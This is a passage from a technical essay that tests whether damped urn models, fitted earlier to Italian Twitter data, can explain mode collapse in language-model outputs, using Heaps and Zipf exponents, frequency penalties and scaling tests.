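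The best evidence about the tail comes from the time metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the 2,150 responses that the original researchers collected from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The labels still covered 144 different comparisons, or 78 after excluding one model that answered with long lists. This is close to the stock-output example with q = 0.9, except that one output dominates instead of five. But these counts pool responses across models, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether each model has such a tail.

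They also tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid the most likely answer. Among responses that could be assigned to one idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. The share of responses that didn't fit any single idea about doubled, so some of the apparent change could come from answers that were harder to classify.

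*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison, and people have also long compared time to a river. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) provides a human baseline for fiction. It took prompts and human stories from a Reddit writing forum, had models write stories from the same prompts, and asked people which of two stories was closer to a third. The human stories were consistently less similar to one another than the models' stories, and stories by the same model were especially alike. These judgments show that the models' stories are more concentrated than human ones on the same prompts, but they aren't frequency counts, so they can't be used to estimate β or the collision probability.

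## The damped repetition model

In many collections, the most common types have more similar frequencies than a power law fitted to the rare types would predict. The five most common ChatGPT jokes are a small example. In *Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect*, Aletti and Crimaldi (2021) explain this pattern with a model in which each appearance of a type makes it more likely to appear again, though the increase is smaller once the type is very common. Each draw can change the probabilities for the next, so the draws are not i.i.d.

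### The urn with triggering

The damped model extends the urn with triggering from *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013). That urn is meant to imitate how one discovery leads to others, as when a song leads a listener to more songs by the same artist. Each color is a type, and each draw is an occurrence of a type. The urn starts with N₀ balls of different colors. After each draw, the ball goes back along with ρ more of the same color. If that color had not been drawn before, ν + 1 balls also go in, each of a different color new to the urn. The drawn type is no longer unseen, so each first appearance raises the number of unseen types in the urn by ν.

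The update function, F, gives the number of balls of a type that has appeared a given number of times. Suppose that n draws have produced D types and that type j has appeared Kⱼ times. The urn contains N₀ + νD balls of unseen types, so the novelty rate is

(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + νD + Σ F(Kⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the D types seen so far. The probability that the next draw is a particular old type c is F(K_c) divided by the same total.

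In the original model, F(k) = ρk + 1. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) lets the first draw of a type add a different number of balls than later draws do. If F(1) = ρ − ν, every draw adds ρ balls, and the urn generates the Pitman–Yor process. For example, with ν = 3, ρ = 5 and F(1) = 2, and ignoring N₀, the urn holds 50,000 balls after 10,000 draws and 1,000 types. Of these, 3,000 are of unseen types, so the novelty rate is 0.06. A type that has appeared 100 times has 497 balls and a probability of about 0.01.

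When ρ is greater than ν, D becomes small compared with n, and the total number of balls approaches ρn. The novelty rate is then about νD/(ρn), which is the Heaps' law rate with β = ν/ρ, or 0.6 in the example. If ν equals ρ, D grows as n/ln n, and if ν is greater than ρ, D grows in proportion to n.

The same urn produces a power law in the rank-frequency plot. When ρ is greater than ν, a type's count grows roughly in proportion to n after its first appearance, so a type that first appeared at draw m has a count of about n/m. The rth new type appears at a draw number proportional to r^(ρ/ν), so counts fall as r^(−ρ/ν). The Zipf exponent is therefore ρ/ν = 1/β, as it is for i.i.d. draws from a power law.

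Tria and colleagues compared the urn model with books, music listening, Wikipedia edits and tags attached to web pages. Their Heaps curves had exponents ranging from 0.45 for the books to 0.78 for the tags. The rank-frequency plots matched the model only in the tail. In the books, frequency fell roughly as 1/r between ranks 10 and 10,000. The curve was flatter for the most frequent words and steeper for rare words.

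To look for triggering itself, Tria and colleagues compared the order of events with shuffled versions of the same data. Related Wikipedia pages and songs by the same artist were more clustered in the real order. Triggering would produce such clusters, but so would people moving from one topic to another for unrelated reasons. The basic urn doesn't favor related types, so reproducing the clustering required an extended version that gives unrelated types a lower weight.

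### Slower growth for common types

Aletti and Crimaldi keep the rule for new types and let F be any increasing function. In the version they apply to Twitter, F grows in proportion to the count up to a threshold z\* and then as its square root:

F(k) = ρk for k below z\*, and F(k) = ρ√(z\*k) from z\* onward.

They also examine a version in which F stays linear after z\* but has a smaller slope, and another in which F grows faster than linearly from the start. The table gives the weight of a type for ρ = 1 and z\* = 100.

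| Update function | Weight after 100 occurrences | After 400 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Square root after z\* | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Half the slope after z\* | 100 | 250 | 5,050 |
| k ln(k + 1) | 462 | 2,398 | 92,104 |

With damping, a type's weight never falls as its number of occurrences increases. A type with 400 occurrences has twice the weight of one with 100, but without damping it would have four times the weight.

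Aletti and Crimaldi distinguish damping from saturation and aging. In saturation, new types stop appearing, so D approaches a finite limit, as in an earlier model of Chinese, Japanese and Korean texts with a limited set of characters. In aging, a type becomes less likely the longer it has been absent, which other researchers had used to explain how people tag web pages. Damping depends only on how many times a type has occurred, so a type with 400 occurrences has the same weight whether it last appeared ten draws ago or ten thousand.

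### Reading F from a rank-frequency plot

F isn't directly observable, but we can work it out from the frequency counts if the shape of the distribution is stable, meaning that the share of types with any given count stays the same as the sample grows. Let f_k be the number of types seen exactly k times and R_k the number seen more than k times. R_k increases by one whenever a type with k occurrences comes up again, which has probability f_k F(k) divided by the total weight. D increases with probability νD divided by the same total, if we ignore N₀. For R_k to remain a fixed share of D, both must grow at the same relative rate, which requires

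F(k)/ν = R_k / f_k.

For example, if 24 types occur exactly 10 times and 240 occur more often, F(10) is 10ν. If 6 types occur exactly 20 times and 120 occur more often, F(20) is 20ν, so F is growing linearly. At high counts, nearly every f_k is 0 or 1, and the ratio is useless unless we first fit a smooth curve.

Aletti and Crimaldi reach an equivalent result with differential equations and a fitted curve. Let z(r) be the count of the type at rank r. They look for a function g that turns the rank-frequency plot into a straight line,

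g(z(r)) = −a ln r + b,

and show that F(k) is then approximately aν/g′(k), where g′ is the derivative of g. For a Zipf plot, g is the logarithm and g′(k) is 1/k, so F(k) = aνk, which is the undamped urn.

Their Twitter plots needed two functions. Below z\*, the logarithm of the count fell in a straight line against ln r, with slope a₂. Above z\*, the square root of the count did, with slope a₁. The formula gives F(k) = a₂νk for the first part and 2a₁ν√k for the second. The two parts of F must agree at the threshold, so a₂z\* = 2a₁√z\*, and therefore

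z\* = 4(a₁/a₂)².

The slopes depend on the threshold that divides the data, so Aletti and Crimaldi repeat the fit for many trial thresholds, calculate z\* from the slopes of each fit, and choose the threshold that equals its own z\*.

The plot determines only the ratio of F to ν, because multiplying F, ν and N₀ by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. The published fits therefore give ρ/ν but not ρ or ν separately.

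### How damping changes the growth of D

With square-root damping, D eventually grows in proportion to n, whatever the value of ρ/ν. The number of types with counts above z falls off as exp(−√z/a₁), which is faster than any power law, so the average number of occurrences per type, n/D, settles at a finite value. Damping raises the Heaps exponent of an urn with ρ greater than ν from below 1 to exactly 1, because it limits the weight of old types and so makes unseen types more likely to be drawn.

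When F has slope ρ₁ up to z\* and a smaller slope ρ₂ beyond it, ρ₂ determines how D grows. D grows linearly if ρ₂ < ν, as n/ln n if ρ₂ = ν, and as n^(ν/ρ₂) if ρ₂ > ν. For example, with ν = 3 and ρ₁ = 5, setting ρ₂ = 4 raises the exponent from 0.6 to 0.75, and setting ρ₂ = 2 raises it to 1.

In this model the common types determine the growth, whereas the rare types do so when the draws are i.i.d. This is because the threshold is a fixed count, so more and more types pass it as the sample grows. When ρ₂ is above ν, those types come to account for nearly all the occurrences, and the total weight approaches ρ₂n.

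This can mislead the estimators described earlier. In the example with a second slope of 4, setting F(1) = 2 makes 60% of the types singletons at any sample size, by the formula for F. The ratio f1/D then gives a Heaps exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.75, and the Good–Turing estimate of the novelty rate is a fifth too low.

The third version, F(k) = ρk ln(k + 1), gives common types more weight than the undamped urn does. Aletti and Crimaldi state that D then grows as ln n. However, the total weight is about ρn ln n, so the novelty rate is νD/(ρn ln n). Setting dD/dn equal to this rate and solving gives growth as (ln n)^(ν/ρ), which matches ln n only if ν = ρ. D grows extremely slowly in either case.

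Research on networks had already found that small changes in reinforcement can have large effects. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz studied a network in which each new site links to an existing one with probability proportional to a power of the number of links it already has. If that power is 1, the number of links per site follows a power law. If it is below 1, the distribution is a stretched exponential, the same kind of curve as the damped head on Twitter. If it is above 1, a single site can collect nearly all the links.

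They also showed that these cases can be hard to tell apart. For counts up to 1,000, the distribution is nearly the same for all powers between about 0.8 and 1. In a database of 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited paper had 8,904 citations, which was consistent with both a power of 0.86 and reinforcement that was linear for high counts. A reinforcement function that is slightly weaker than linear from the first repetition is therefore a natural alternative to one with a threshold.

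### Two Italian Twitter datasets

Aletti and Crimaldi fitted the square-root version to Italian tweets about migration (January and February 2019) and COVID-19 (February to April 2020). They treated each original tweet as a type and each retweet, quote or reply as another occurrence of it. The items were therefore whole posts that people chose to share, rather than words or a language model's tokens.

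| | Migration | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,066,677 | 4,580,781 |
| Distinct tweets | 210,190 | 1,447,623 |
| Occurrences of the most common tweet | 3,694 | 4,818 |
| a₁ | 7.07 | 8.68 |
| a₂ = ρ/ν | 1.13 | 0.895 |
| z\* | 157 | 376 |

The range they give for the rank at which the plot changes shape corresponds to between 540 and 1,170 tweets above the threshold in the migration data, and between 850 and 1,610 in the COVID-19 data. The damped part of the curve covers less than 0.6% of the distinct tweets in the migration data and about 0.1% in the COVID-19 data. But according to the fitted curves, these tweets account for 22% to 48% of the migration posts and 16% to 30% of the COVID-19 posts.

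A single power law does not fit the most common tweets. Extending the tail of the migration plot to rank 1 would give the most common tweet at least 190,000 occurrences, about 50 times the actual 3,694. The square-root curve gives between 3,200 and 3,900, which agrees well with the actual count. For COVID-19, the power law gives at least 158,000 and the square-root curve between 6,100 and 7,000. The actual count is 4,818, so the curve is far closer but still at least a quarter too high.

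This is good evidence that the head is flatter than the tail, but much weaker evidence that damping is the cause. Aletti and Crimaldi chose the logarithm and the square root by looking at the same plots that the model then reproduced. They did not hold out any data or compare the fit with rival models, such as reinforcement that is slightly weaker than linear throughout. The formula also gives an F for almost any smooth rank-frequency plot, including one from independent draws.

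Aletti and Crimaldi made two further checks. First, they found that D grew linearly in both datasets, as the damped model predicts. The undamped urn also predicts linear growth for the COVID-19 data, because ρ/ν is below 1, so only the migration data could favor damping on this point. For those data, the undamped urn predicts an exponent of 1/1.13, or 0.88. Second, they compared the gaps between successive occurrences of the same tweet with gaps in simulated data. The plots looked similar, but the simulations used a range of example parameters, and they gave no numerical measure of the agreement.

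The average number of occurrences per tweet would be a stricter test. The formula for F implies that the share of types with more than k occurrences is the product of F(j)/(F(j) + ν) for j from 1 to k. Adding these shares over every k from 0 upward gives the average, n/D. If F(1) = ρ, as in the simulations, the fitted parameters imply about 10.2 occurrences per tweet for migration and 5.7 for COVID-19, but the actual averages were 5.1 and 3.2. A smaller F(1) would lower the predictions, since more tweets would never be shared, but the article reports no fitted value for F(1).

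Aging is a plausible alternative explanation for the flat head. People mostly share recent posts, and a tweet with thousands of shares is usually old, so its growth may slow because of its age. Comparing tweets with equal share counts but different ages could separate the two explanations. Under damping, they would be equally likely to be shared next, whereas under aging, the one shared more recently would be more likely. Aletti and Crimaldi accept that damping is partly related to age but don't run this comparison.

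They point out other limits. Both datasets cover only one or two months, and both topics were already attracting a lot of attention when the data were collected. For topics that gain and lose attention quickly, such as a natural disaster, they expect stronger damping and suggest that F may need to change over time.

### A core vocabulary instead of damping

On log-log axes, the rank-frequency curve of human vocabulary is also flatter for common words than for rare ones. Gerlach and Altmann (2012) explain this without damping in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*. They used Google's counts of words in several million books to compare seven distributions, each with at most two free parameters. For English collections of more than a billion words, a combination of two power laws fitted best, with frequency falling as 1/r up to rank r = 7,873 and as r^(−1.77) beyond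 it. None of the seven fitted exactly, as expected with so much data.

Their model divides words into a finite core of common words that almost any text needs and a practically unlimited remaining vocabulary. Using a core word for the first time doesn't affect the chance of further new words, but each new word from outside the core reduces it slightly. Words already in use recur in proportion to their counts, as in the undamped urn. Vocabulary grows in proportion to text length while most new words come from the core, and then in proportion to text length raised to the power 1/1.77, or about 0.56. A simpler calculation, which uses fixed word frequencies and adjusts for the rare words missing from Google's data, stays within 50% of the actual vocabulary size over nine orders of magnitude in collection size.

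Aletti and Crimaldi say their framework can also account for plots with two power laws. It can reproduce the English plot at one sample size by setting ρ₁/ν to 1.77 and ρ₂/ν to 1. But with these values, the damped urn's vocabulary grows as n/ln n, which is close to linear, while Gerlach and Altmann's model and data have a growth exponent of 0.56.

The models also predict different positions for the bend in a larger sample. With a core vocabulary it stays at a fixed rank, whereas with damping it stays at a fixed count. In Gerlach and Altmann's fit, the word at rank 7,873 appears about 12,000 times in a billion words and 1.2 million times in a hundred billion. When they fitted separate years of books, the bend stayed between ranks 7,000 and 12,000, and in the English Wikipedia it was at rank 7,830. These results favor a fixed rank for vocabulary in books.

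Damping can be reconciled with these results if it shaped the language over centuries and each collection of books is a random sample of the result, because the bend would then also stay at the same rank. Gerlach and Altmann do treat each collection as a small sample from a language that has already developed, rather than as the whole history of the process. The comparison therefore counts against the damped urn only as a description of the collection itself, which is how Aletti and Crimaldi apply it to tweets. A simple test would be to measure the bend in the first tenth of each Twitter dataset and again in the whole, to see whether it stays at the same count.

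### Later work

No other fit of a damped update function seems to have been published. In *Interacting innovation processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti (2023) connected several urns so that a discovery in one could lead to discoveries in the others. They tested this model on data from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, but used linear reinforcement. Santoro and colleagues also used the undamped urn to study the gaps between new types.

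In *Triggered urn models for frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, Crimaldi, Ghiglietti and colleagues (2026) keep a general F but replace triggering with a probability of a new type at each step that may change over time but doesn't depend on what has already appeared. They assume that this probability stays below some fixed value less than 1, and prove that every type recurs forever if the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is infinite. If the sum is finite, exactly one type recurs forever and the others eventually stop appearing. The sum is infinite for square-root, linear and k ln(k + 1) reinforcement, and finite for k². A model therefore doesn't need damping to prevent one type from taking over completely.

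The model was applied to questions about Amazon products, using a linear F and grouping similar questions into types. The growth of D gave Heaps exponents of 0.70 for car products, 0.75 for phones and 0.76 for electronics. These imply Zipf exponents of 1.43, 1.33 and 1.32, but the measured values were only 1.21, 1.00 and 1.11. A flatter head in the distribution could explain part of this gap. However, a simulation of a linear F in the same study also gave a Zipf exponent that was too low, 1.31 instead of 1.43, so damping may not be needed to explain the gap. The clustering method also required the number of groups to be chosen in advance, which fixed the final value of D and could have affected all of these exponents.

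One example shows a problem with using square-root damping more widely. If the chance of a new type falls as a power of n, D grows more slowly than n, and the method for reading F from a rank-frequency plot fails because a quantity that must approach a positive constant approaches zero. In the original urn, square-root damping forces D to grow linearly. Neither version can therefore combine a square-root head with a Heaps exponent below 1, although the version with two slopes allows such an exponent if the second slope is greater than ν.

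## Whether damping describes mode collapse

No published study appears to have fitted the damped model to language-model output, so this section relies on calculations from the damped model's formulas and checks them against separate measurements of language models.

The calculations use the steepness of the rank-frequency plot, which is how fast the logarithm of the count falls as the logarithm of the rank rises. Rearranging the earlier formula for F gives

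F(k)/ν = k × (steepness at count k).

A power law has the same steepness everywhere, so F is linear. With square-root damping, the steepness above the threshold is (ρ/ν)√(z\*/k), which halves each time the count k quadruples.

### One dominant output

Damping makes the most common types rarer than a power law fitted to the tail would predict, whereas collapse onto one output makes that output far more common. In the 2,150 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues labeled, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. A power law through the thief and weaving figures would put the river at 7.6%, and a steeper one, with a Zipf exponent of 5/3, would put it at 14%.

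The steepness of this plot is about 0.8 between the second and third comparisons and 4.3 between the first and second. F would therefore have to grow faster than the count, the opposite of damping. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes both cases for a user who chooses between two recommended items. If reinforcement grows more slowly than the number of clicks, the two items' shares even out, and if it grows faster, one item eventually gets all the clicks.

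The novelty rate also changes in the wrong direction, since damping raises it and stock outputs lower it.

This objection is much weaker when several outputs share the top of the distribution. In the character-name study, the most common name made up 20.9% of a model's characters on average and the next four about 6% each, which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1.1. Averaging over models may have smoothed out differences between them, but these figures show no sign of damping or its opposite. The ChatGPT joke collection is clearly collapsed and still has the shape expected under damping, with a steepness of only about 0.36 between ranks 1 and 5 and at least 1.5 between ranks 5 and 13.

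### Why the number of types can't keep growing in proportion to n

Square-root damping makes D(n) grow in proportion to n in the long run. D(n) can't grow this fast with independent draws from a fixed list of types, even if the list is infinite. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives a short proof.

Sort the types from most to least probable and choose any whole number J. The J most common types can add at most J to D(n). Each draw lands on one of the remaining types with probability t = p_(J+1) + p_(J+2) + …, so on average those types add at most nt. Therefore

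E[D(n)] ≤ J + nt, and E[D(n)]/n ≤ J/n + t.

As n grows, J/n goes to zero and only t is left. The probabilities add up to 1, so we can make t as small as we like by choosing a larger J. The ratio therefore tends to zero.

For example, with a Zipf exponent of 1.5 and J = 10,000, t is about 0.0077. After a million draws, the expected number of types is at most about 17,700, or 1.8% of the draws. The power-law formula gives about 14,100. Gnedin and colleagues also present Samuel Karlin's stronger result that D(n) divided by its expected value tends to 1 with probability 1, so the conclusion holds for a single long sample as well as for the average.

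The proof covers any model with fixed settings and a maximum response length, because such a model has only finitely many possible responses. But it describes long-run behavior, which a real sample may be far too small to show. The 200-token responses described earlier would almost never repeat exactly, so their curve would rise in proportion to n for thousands of draws. Garbled strings can have the same effect. A straight accumulation curve is therefore no evidence for damping.

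Counting only the types that have appeared at least twice removes most of this problem. One example is an urn with ρ/ν = 5/3, z\* = 100 and square-root damping, with F reduced by ν at every count so that the rare types have the same frequency counts as independent draws from a power law. In the long run, D(n) is about 6.3% of n, and 40% of those types have appeared more than once, so the number of repeated types also grows in proportion to n, at about 2.5% of n. With independent draws, the number of repeated types divided by n must tend to zero, even if a steady stream of strings that never recur makes D(n) grow linearly.

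### Separate calls have no memory

Each draw from the urn changes the probabilities for the next draw, but separate calls to a language model don't affect each other. If a model compares time to a river in 90% of its responses, the probability of that comparison is 90% on both the first call and the thousandth, regardless of the earlier responses. The urn might describe the resulting counts, but its mechanism can't have produced them.

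Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) express the same difference as a formula in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*. They compare language models with a general model of cultural evolution, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its current popularity raised to a power J, multiplied by a term for its usefulness. With J = 1 and no weight on usefulness, people only copy one another. The formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities has no popularity term, which corresponds to J = 0. Popularity affects these probabilities only through the text the model learned from.

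Despite this difference, the two kinds of text can have nearly the same exponents. Bentley and colleagues compared answers by people and by GPT-3.5 and found Heaps exponents of 0.539 for the people and 0.522 for the model, and Zipf exponents of 1.681 and 1.741, respectively. The differences are larger than the reported error ranges, but one couldn't tell from these exponents which text came from a process with copying. The model is old and the answers cover many questions, so the results are weak evidence about repeated responses to a single prompt.

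Repeating the experiment would show the difference more clearly. In an urn, chance in the early draws decides which types become common, so a second run from the same starting point would usually end up with different common types. A language model's most common outputs should be the same in every run. Schaeffer and colleagues' new collection of time metaphors came from different models than the original collection, and the river was still the most common comparison by a wide margin.

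A process with memory can sometimes model one without it. The Pitman–Yor rule, for example, can describe the predictions of an observer learning about a fixed distribution. This interpretation requires an exchangeable sequence, which behaves like independent draws from a distribution chosen at random beforehand. In such a sequence, the number of types seen more than once can't grow in proportion to the number of draws, n. Under square-root damping it does, so someone who fits the damped model to separate calls can't defend it as a way of learning about the language model's probabilities.

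Retraining a model on its own outputs does introduce memory. In the system that Avestimehr and colleagues analyze, however, this memory favors early discoveries, which is the opposite of damping.

### Several templates of similar frequency

If a model favors several templates and uses them about equally often, the top of its rank-frequency plot is flat, as it is under damping, but the two plots differ just below the favored templates.

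In the earlier example, each of the five stock outputs makes up 18% of responses, while the next most common output makes up about 0.75%. The count therefore falls by a factor of 24 between ranks 5 and 6, which requires a steepness of 17. In a damped plot, the steepness never exceeds its value in the tail, ρ/ν. With ρ/ν = 5/3, the count should fall by a factor of only about 1.36 between those ranks. Chance makes real gaps uneven, but it would hardly turn that into a factor of 24.

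The identity implies that F would have to be very large between the counts of the sixth and fifth outputs, where the plot is almost vertical, and then fall to nearly zero at the higher count the five favorites share, where the plot is flat. The damped model requires F to increase with the count, so again no allowed choice of F reproduces this plot.

The two explanations are harder to separate if the favorites differ in frequency or the outputs below them are fairly common. The joke collection, for example, has no such sharp drop after its favorites, and unequal favorites would explain its counts as well as damping would. The invented model used earlier as the state before collapse also has a smoothly flattened head, even though its draws are independent. Its steepness is 0.2 at the most common output, reaches half its tail value of 5/3 between ranks 7 and 8, and approaches the full value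 only for much rarer outputs.

### The best case for the damped model

The damped model may still be useful as a compact description, because a fitted F describes both the head and the tail of the distribution. The Heaps exponent can entirely miss a collapse onto stock outputs, while top-five shares and the collision probability give little information about the tail. If training flattened the head and left the tail unchanged, the threshold or the growth of F above it would change while ρ/ν stayed the same. Comparing fits before and after training could therefore show where the distribution had changed.

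For separate calls, this comparison works only if both samples are the same size. Doubling a sample from a fixed distribution roughly doubles the counts of the common types and therefore the count at which the plot begins to flatten. Comparing 1,000 responses from one model with 10,000 from another could show a tenfold difference in z\* even if the models had identical distributions. The top-five share and the matching-pair estimate of the collision probability are usually better for detecting a change in the head, because they are much less sensitive to sample size and don't require fitting an urn.

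Dropping the damping and letting F grow faster for common types would also allow a dominant output. But if F grows as the square of the count, the total weight in the urn with triggering grows roughly as n², and the novelty rate falls so quickly that new types eventually stop appearing. The FAQ urn of Crimaldi and colleagues avoids this by setting the probability of new types separately, but with such an F every type except one eventually stops recurring. Neither urn can represent a language model that keeps comparing time to a river in 90% of responses and to a thief in 4.5%.

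A less extreme F stays linear but has a steeper slope above the threshold, so the common types can keep stable shares. However, that slope also controls the growth of D(n) in this urn. With a steepness of 5/3 in the tail and 4.3 in the head, the Heaps exponent falls from 0.6 to about 0.23. A collapse onto stock outputs leaves the exponent at 0.6, so a steeper F could match the rank-frequency plot at one sample size but would predict the wrong accumulation curve.

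The mixture used earlier describes mode collapse more simply, by adding a few stock outputs to an unchanged power law. It has about as many parameters as the damped urn, allows the head and tail of the distribution to change independently, and agrees with what we know about separate calls.

### Frequency penalties inside one text

Within a single response, a language model does have a memory, and some sampling settings use it to discourage repetition. A frequency penalty lowers a token's logit in proportion to the number of times the token has already appeared. A presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount after the first appearance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version that OpenAI's interface uses. With φ for the frequency penalty, ψ for the presence penalty and ℓ for the original logit, the logit after k appearances is

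ℓ′ = ℓ − φk − ψ, where ψ applies only if k is at least 1.

If the software subtracts a frequency penalty of φ per appearance before dividing the logits by the temperature T, the penalty multiplies the weight of a token that has appeared k times by exp(−φk/T). At T = 1 and φ = 0.5, the middle of the range that *LZ Penalty* (2025) tests against repetition loops, one appearance reduces the weight to 61% of its original value and ten reduce it to 0.7%. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) writes the formula with the penalty subtracted after the division by T. The two versions agree at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 the exponent is twice as large in the first version.

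A frequency penalty does damp repetition, but much more strongly than the damped F. In the urn, more appearances always mean more weight. To turn linear reinforcement into square-root reinforcement, a penalty would have to lower the logit by (T/2) ln(k/z\*), which is only 0.69 at T = 1, k = 400 and z\* = 100, whereas a frequency penalty of 0.5 would lower it by 200.

A model's own tendency to repeat itself can offset part of the penalty. Suppose that a token's weight would grow as ρk without one. With the penalty it is

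F(k) = ρk exp(−φk/T),

which rises until k = T/φ and then falls. At T = 1 and φ = 0.5, the peak comes after only two appearances. A penalty of 0.01 would delay it until the hundredth, but F would still decrease after that, which the damped model doesn't allow.

The penalty also produces a different rank-frequency plot. Suppose that, apart from the penalty, every token comes from the same power law with exponent α = 1.5. Common tokens appear more often than rare ones until the penalty cancels their advantage. After that, the counts of two tokens of ranks r and s differ by about (α/φ) ln(s/r). With φ = 0.5, the most common token appears only about 21 more times than the token of rank 1,000, however long the text is. The count therefore falls linearly with the logarithm of rank, whereas the square root of the count did so for the common tweets, and the logarithm of the count does so for a power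 law. Real text has a different distribution at every position, so it would follow this pattern only loosely.

A presence penalty corresponds to a different change in the urn. It multiplies the weight of every used token by exp(−ψ/T), whatever its count, which has the same effect as dividing ρ by a constant. With ψ = 0.5 and T = 1, this would raise an urn's Heaps exponent from 0.6 to 0.99, and its F would still be linear.

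Repetition penalties work only if they count the right unit. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a language model converted to read and write single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256 entries. The model fell into repetition loops on long inputs, and frequency and presence penalties had no effect. Every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalties lower the probability of nearly all plausible bytes and can't single out the repeated phrase. The developers instead detected loops from sequences of bytes. They used the detector only to interrupt loops, because a rule against repeated bytes would have triggered wrongly at 41% of steps in normal text.

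Penalties of this kind do little to reduce mode collapse across calls. The count resets with each response, so the thousandth joke is not penalized for repeating the previous 999. Within one short joke, the penalties also have little effect on the important words, most of which appear only once or twice.

### Testing whether the bend moves

The damped urn and a fixed distribution can produce the same rank-frequency plot at one sample size. As the sample grows, however, the bend stays at the same count in the urn's plot and at the same rank in the fixed distribution's plot, as in the comparison with a core vocabulary.

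The table shows this for the urn with ρ/ν = 5/3 and z\* = 100 and for a fixed distribution chosen to give the same counts after 100,000 responses. The counts are invented. The urn's values come from its long-run formulas, which a simulation would match only approximately.

| | n = 100,000 | 2n = 200,000 | 4n = 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct types, urn | 6,340 | 12,700 | 25,300 |
| Distinct types, fixed distribution | 6,340 | 9,610 | 14,600 |
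| Count of the most common type, urn | 2,840 | 3,490 | 4,210 |
| Count of the most common type, fixed distribution | 2,840 | 5,680 | 11,360 |
| Start of the bend, urn | count 100, rank 181 | count 100, rank 362 | count 100, rank 724 |
| Start of the bend, fixed distribution | count 100, rank 181 | count 200, rank 181 | count 400, rank 181 |

The count of the most common type is enough to distinguish the two explanations. In the second 100,000 responses, a fixed distribution should produce that type about 2,840 times, with a standard error of about 75, while the damped urn should produce it only about 650 times. A gain smaller than the fixed distribution predicts wouldn't prove damping, however, because an undamped urn also predicts one. Crimaldi and colleagues show that each type's count grows as n^(1−p) if the novelty rate is a constant p and F is linear. At p = 0.063, doubling the sample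 would then multiply the leading count by 1.91, compared with 2 for a fixed distribution and 1.23 for the damped urn.

The bend is hard to locate because the steepness changes gradually. An easier approach is to plot the curves for all three sample sizes together and see which rescaling makes them coincide. If the draws come from a fixed distribution, the curves should coincide when each count is divided by n. If the draws come from the damped urn, the curves should coincide when each rank is divided by D(n) and the counts are left unchanged, which is the scaling Aletti and Crimaldi use in their derivation.

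In *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law*, Font-Clos, Boleda and Corral (2013) applied the first rescaling to seven long novels, comparing the opening portions of each with the complete text. Dividing word counts by text length made the curves for each novel coincide, except for the rarest words. When they grouped inflected forms such as "dog" and "dogs", each distribution had a clear bend, which stayed at the same relative frequency and so moved to higher counts as the text grew. Although an author remembers what came earlier in a book, the bend behaved as it would with a fixed distribution.

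Other researchers disputed this result because the curves didn't coincide for words with fewer than about ten occurrences. Corral and Font-Clos replied in *Dependence of exponents on text length versus finite-size scaling for word-frequency distributions* (2018) that the rule applies only above that level. For the *Harry Potter* books, they fitted a power law to words above a cutoff proportional to text length, from 1,024 occurrences in the full series to 2 in a fragment 1/500 as long. The exponents stayed between 2.05 and 2.18. They chose the proportional cutoff themselves, so this result shows only that such a cutoff is consistent with the data. They also compared whole rescaled distributions and found no systematic difference between lengths. This is stronger evidence because the comparison assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions.

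For language models, the smaller samples must be the first n and 2n responses in the order the model produced them. A random half of any collection contains about half the occurrences of each common type, so shuffling would make even a damped urn look like a fixed distribution. The prompt and settings should also stay the same. *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions* (2014) argues that combining different texts can create a second range in the rank-frequency plot, so a bend in a pooled sample may come from the pooling.

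The test's outcome is almost certain in advance for separate calls to an unchanged model, because nothing carries over from one call to the next. The test would be more informative for long texts, conversations where earlier answers stay in the model's context, and models retrained on their own outputs, because earlier outputs can then change later probabilities. In these cases, a bend that stayed at a fixed count would be the first direct evidence of damping in a language model.
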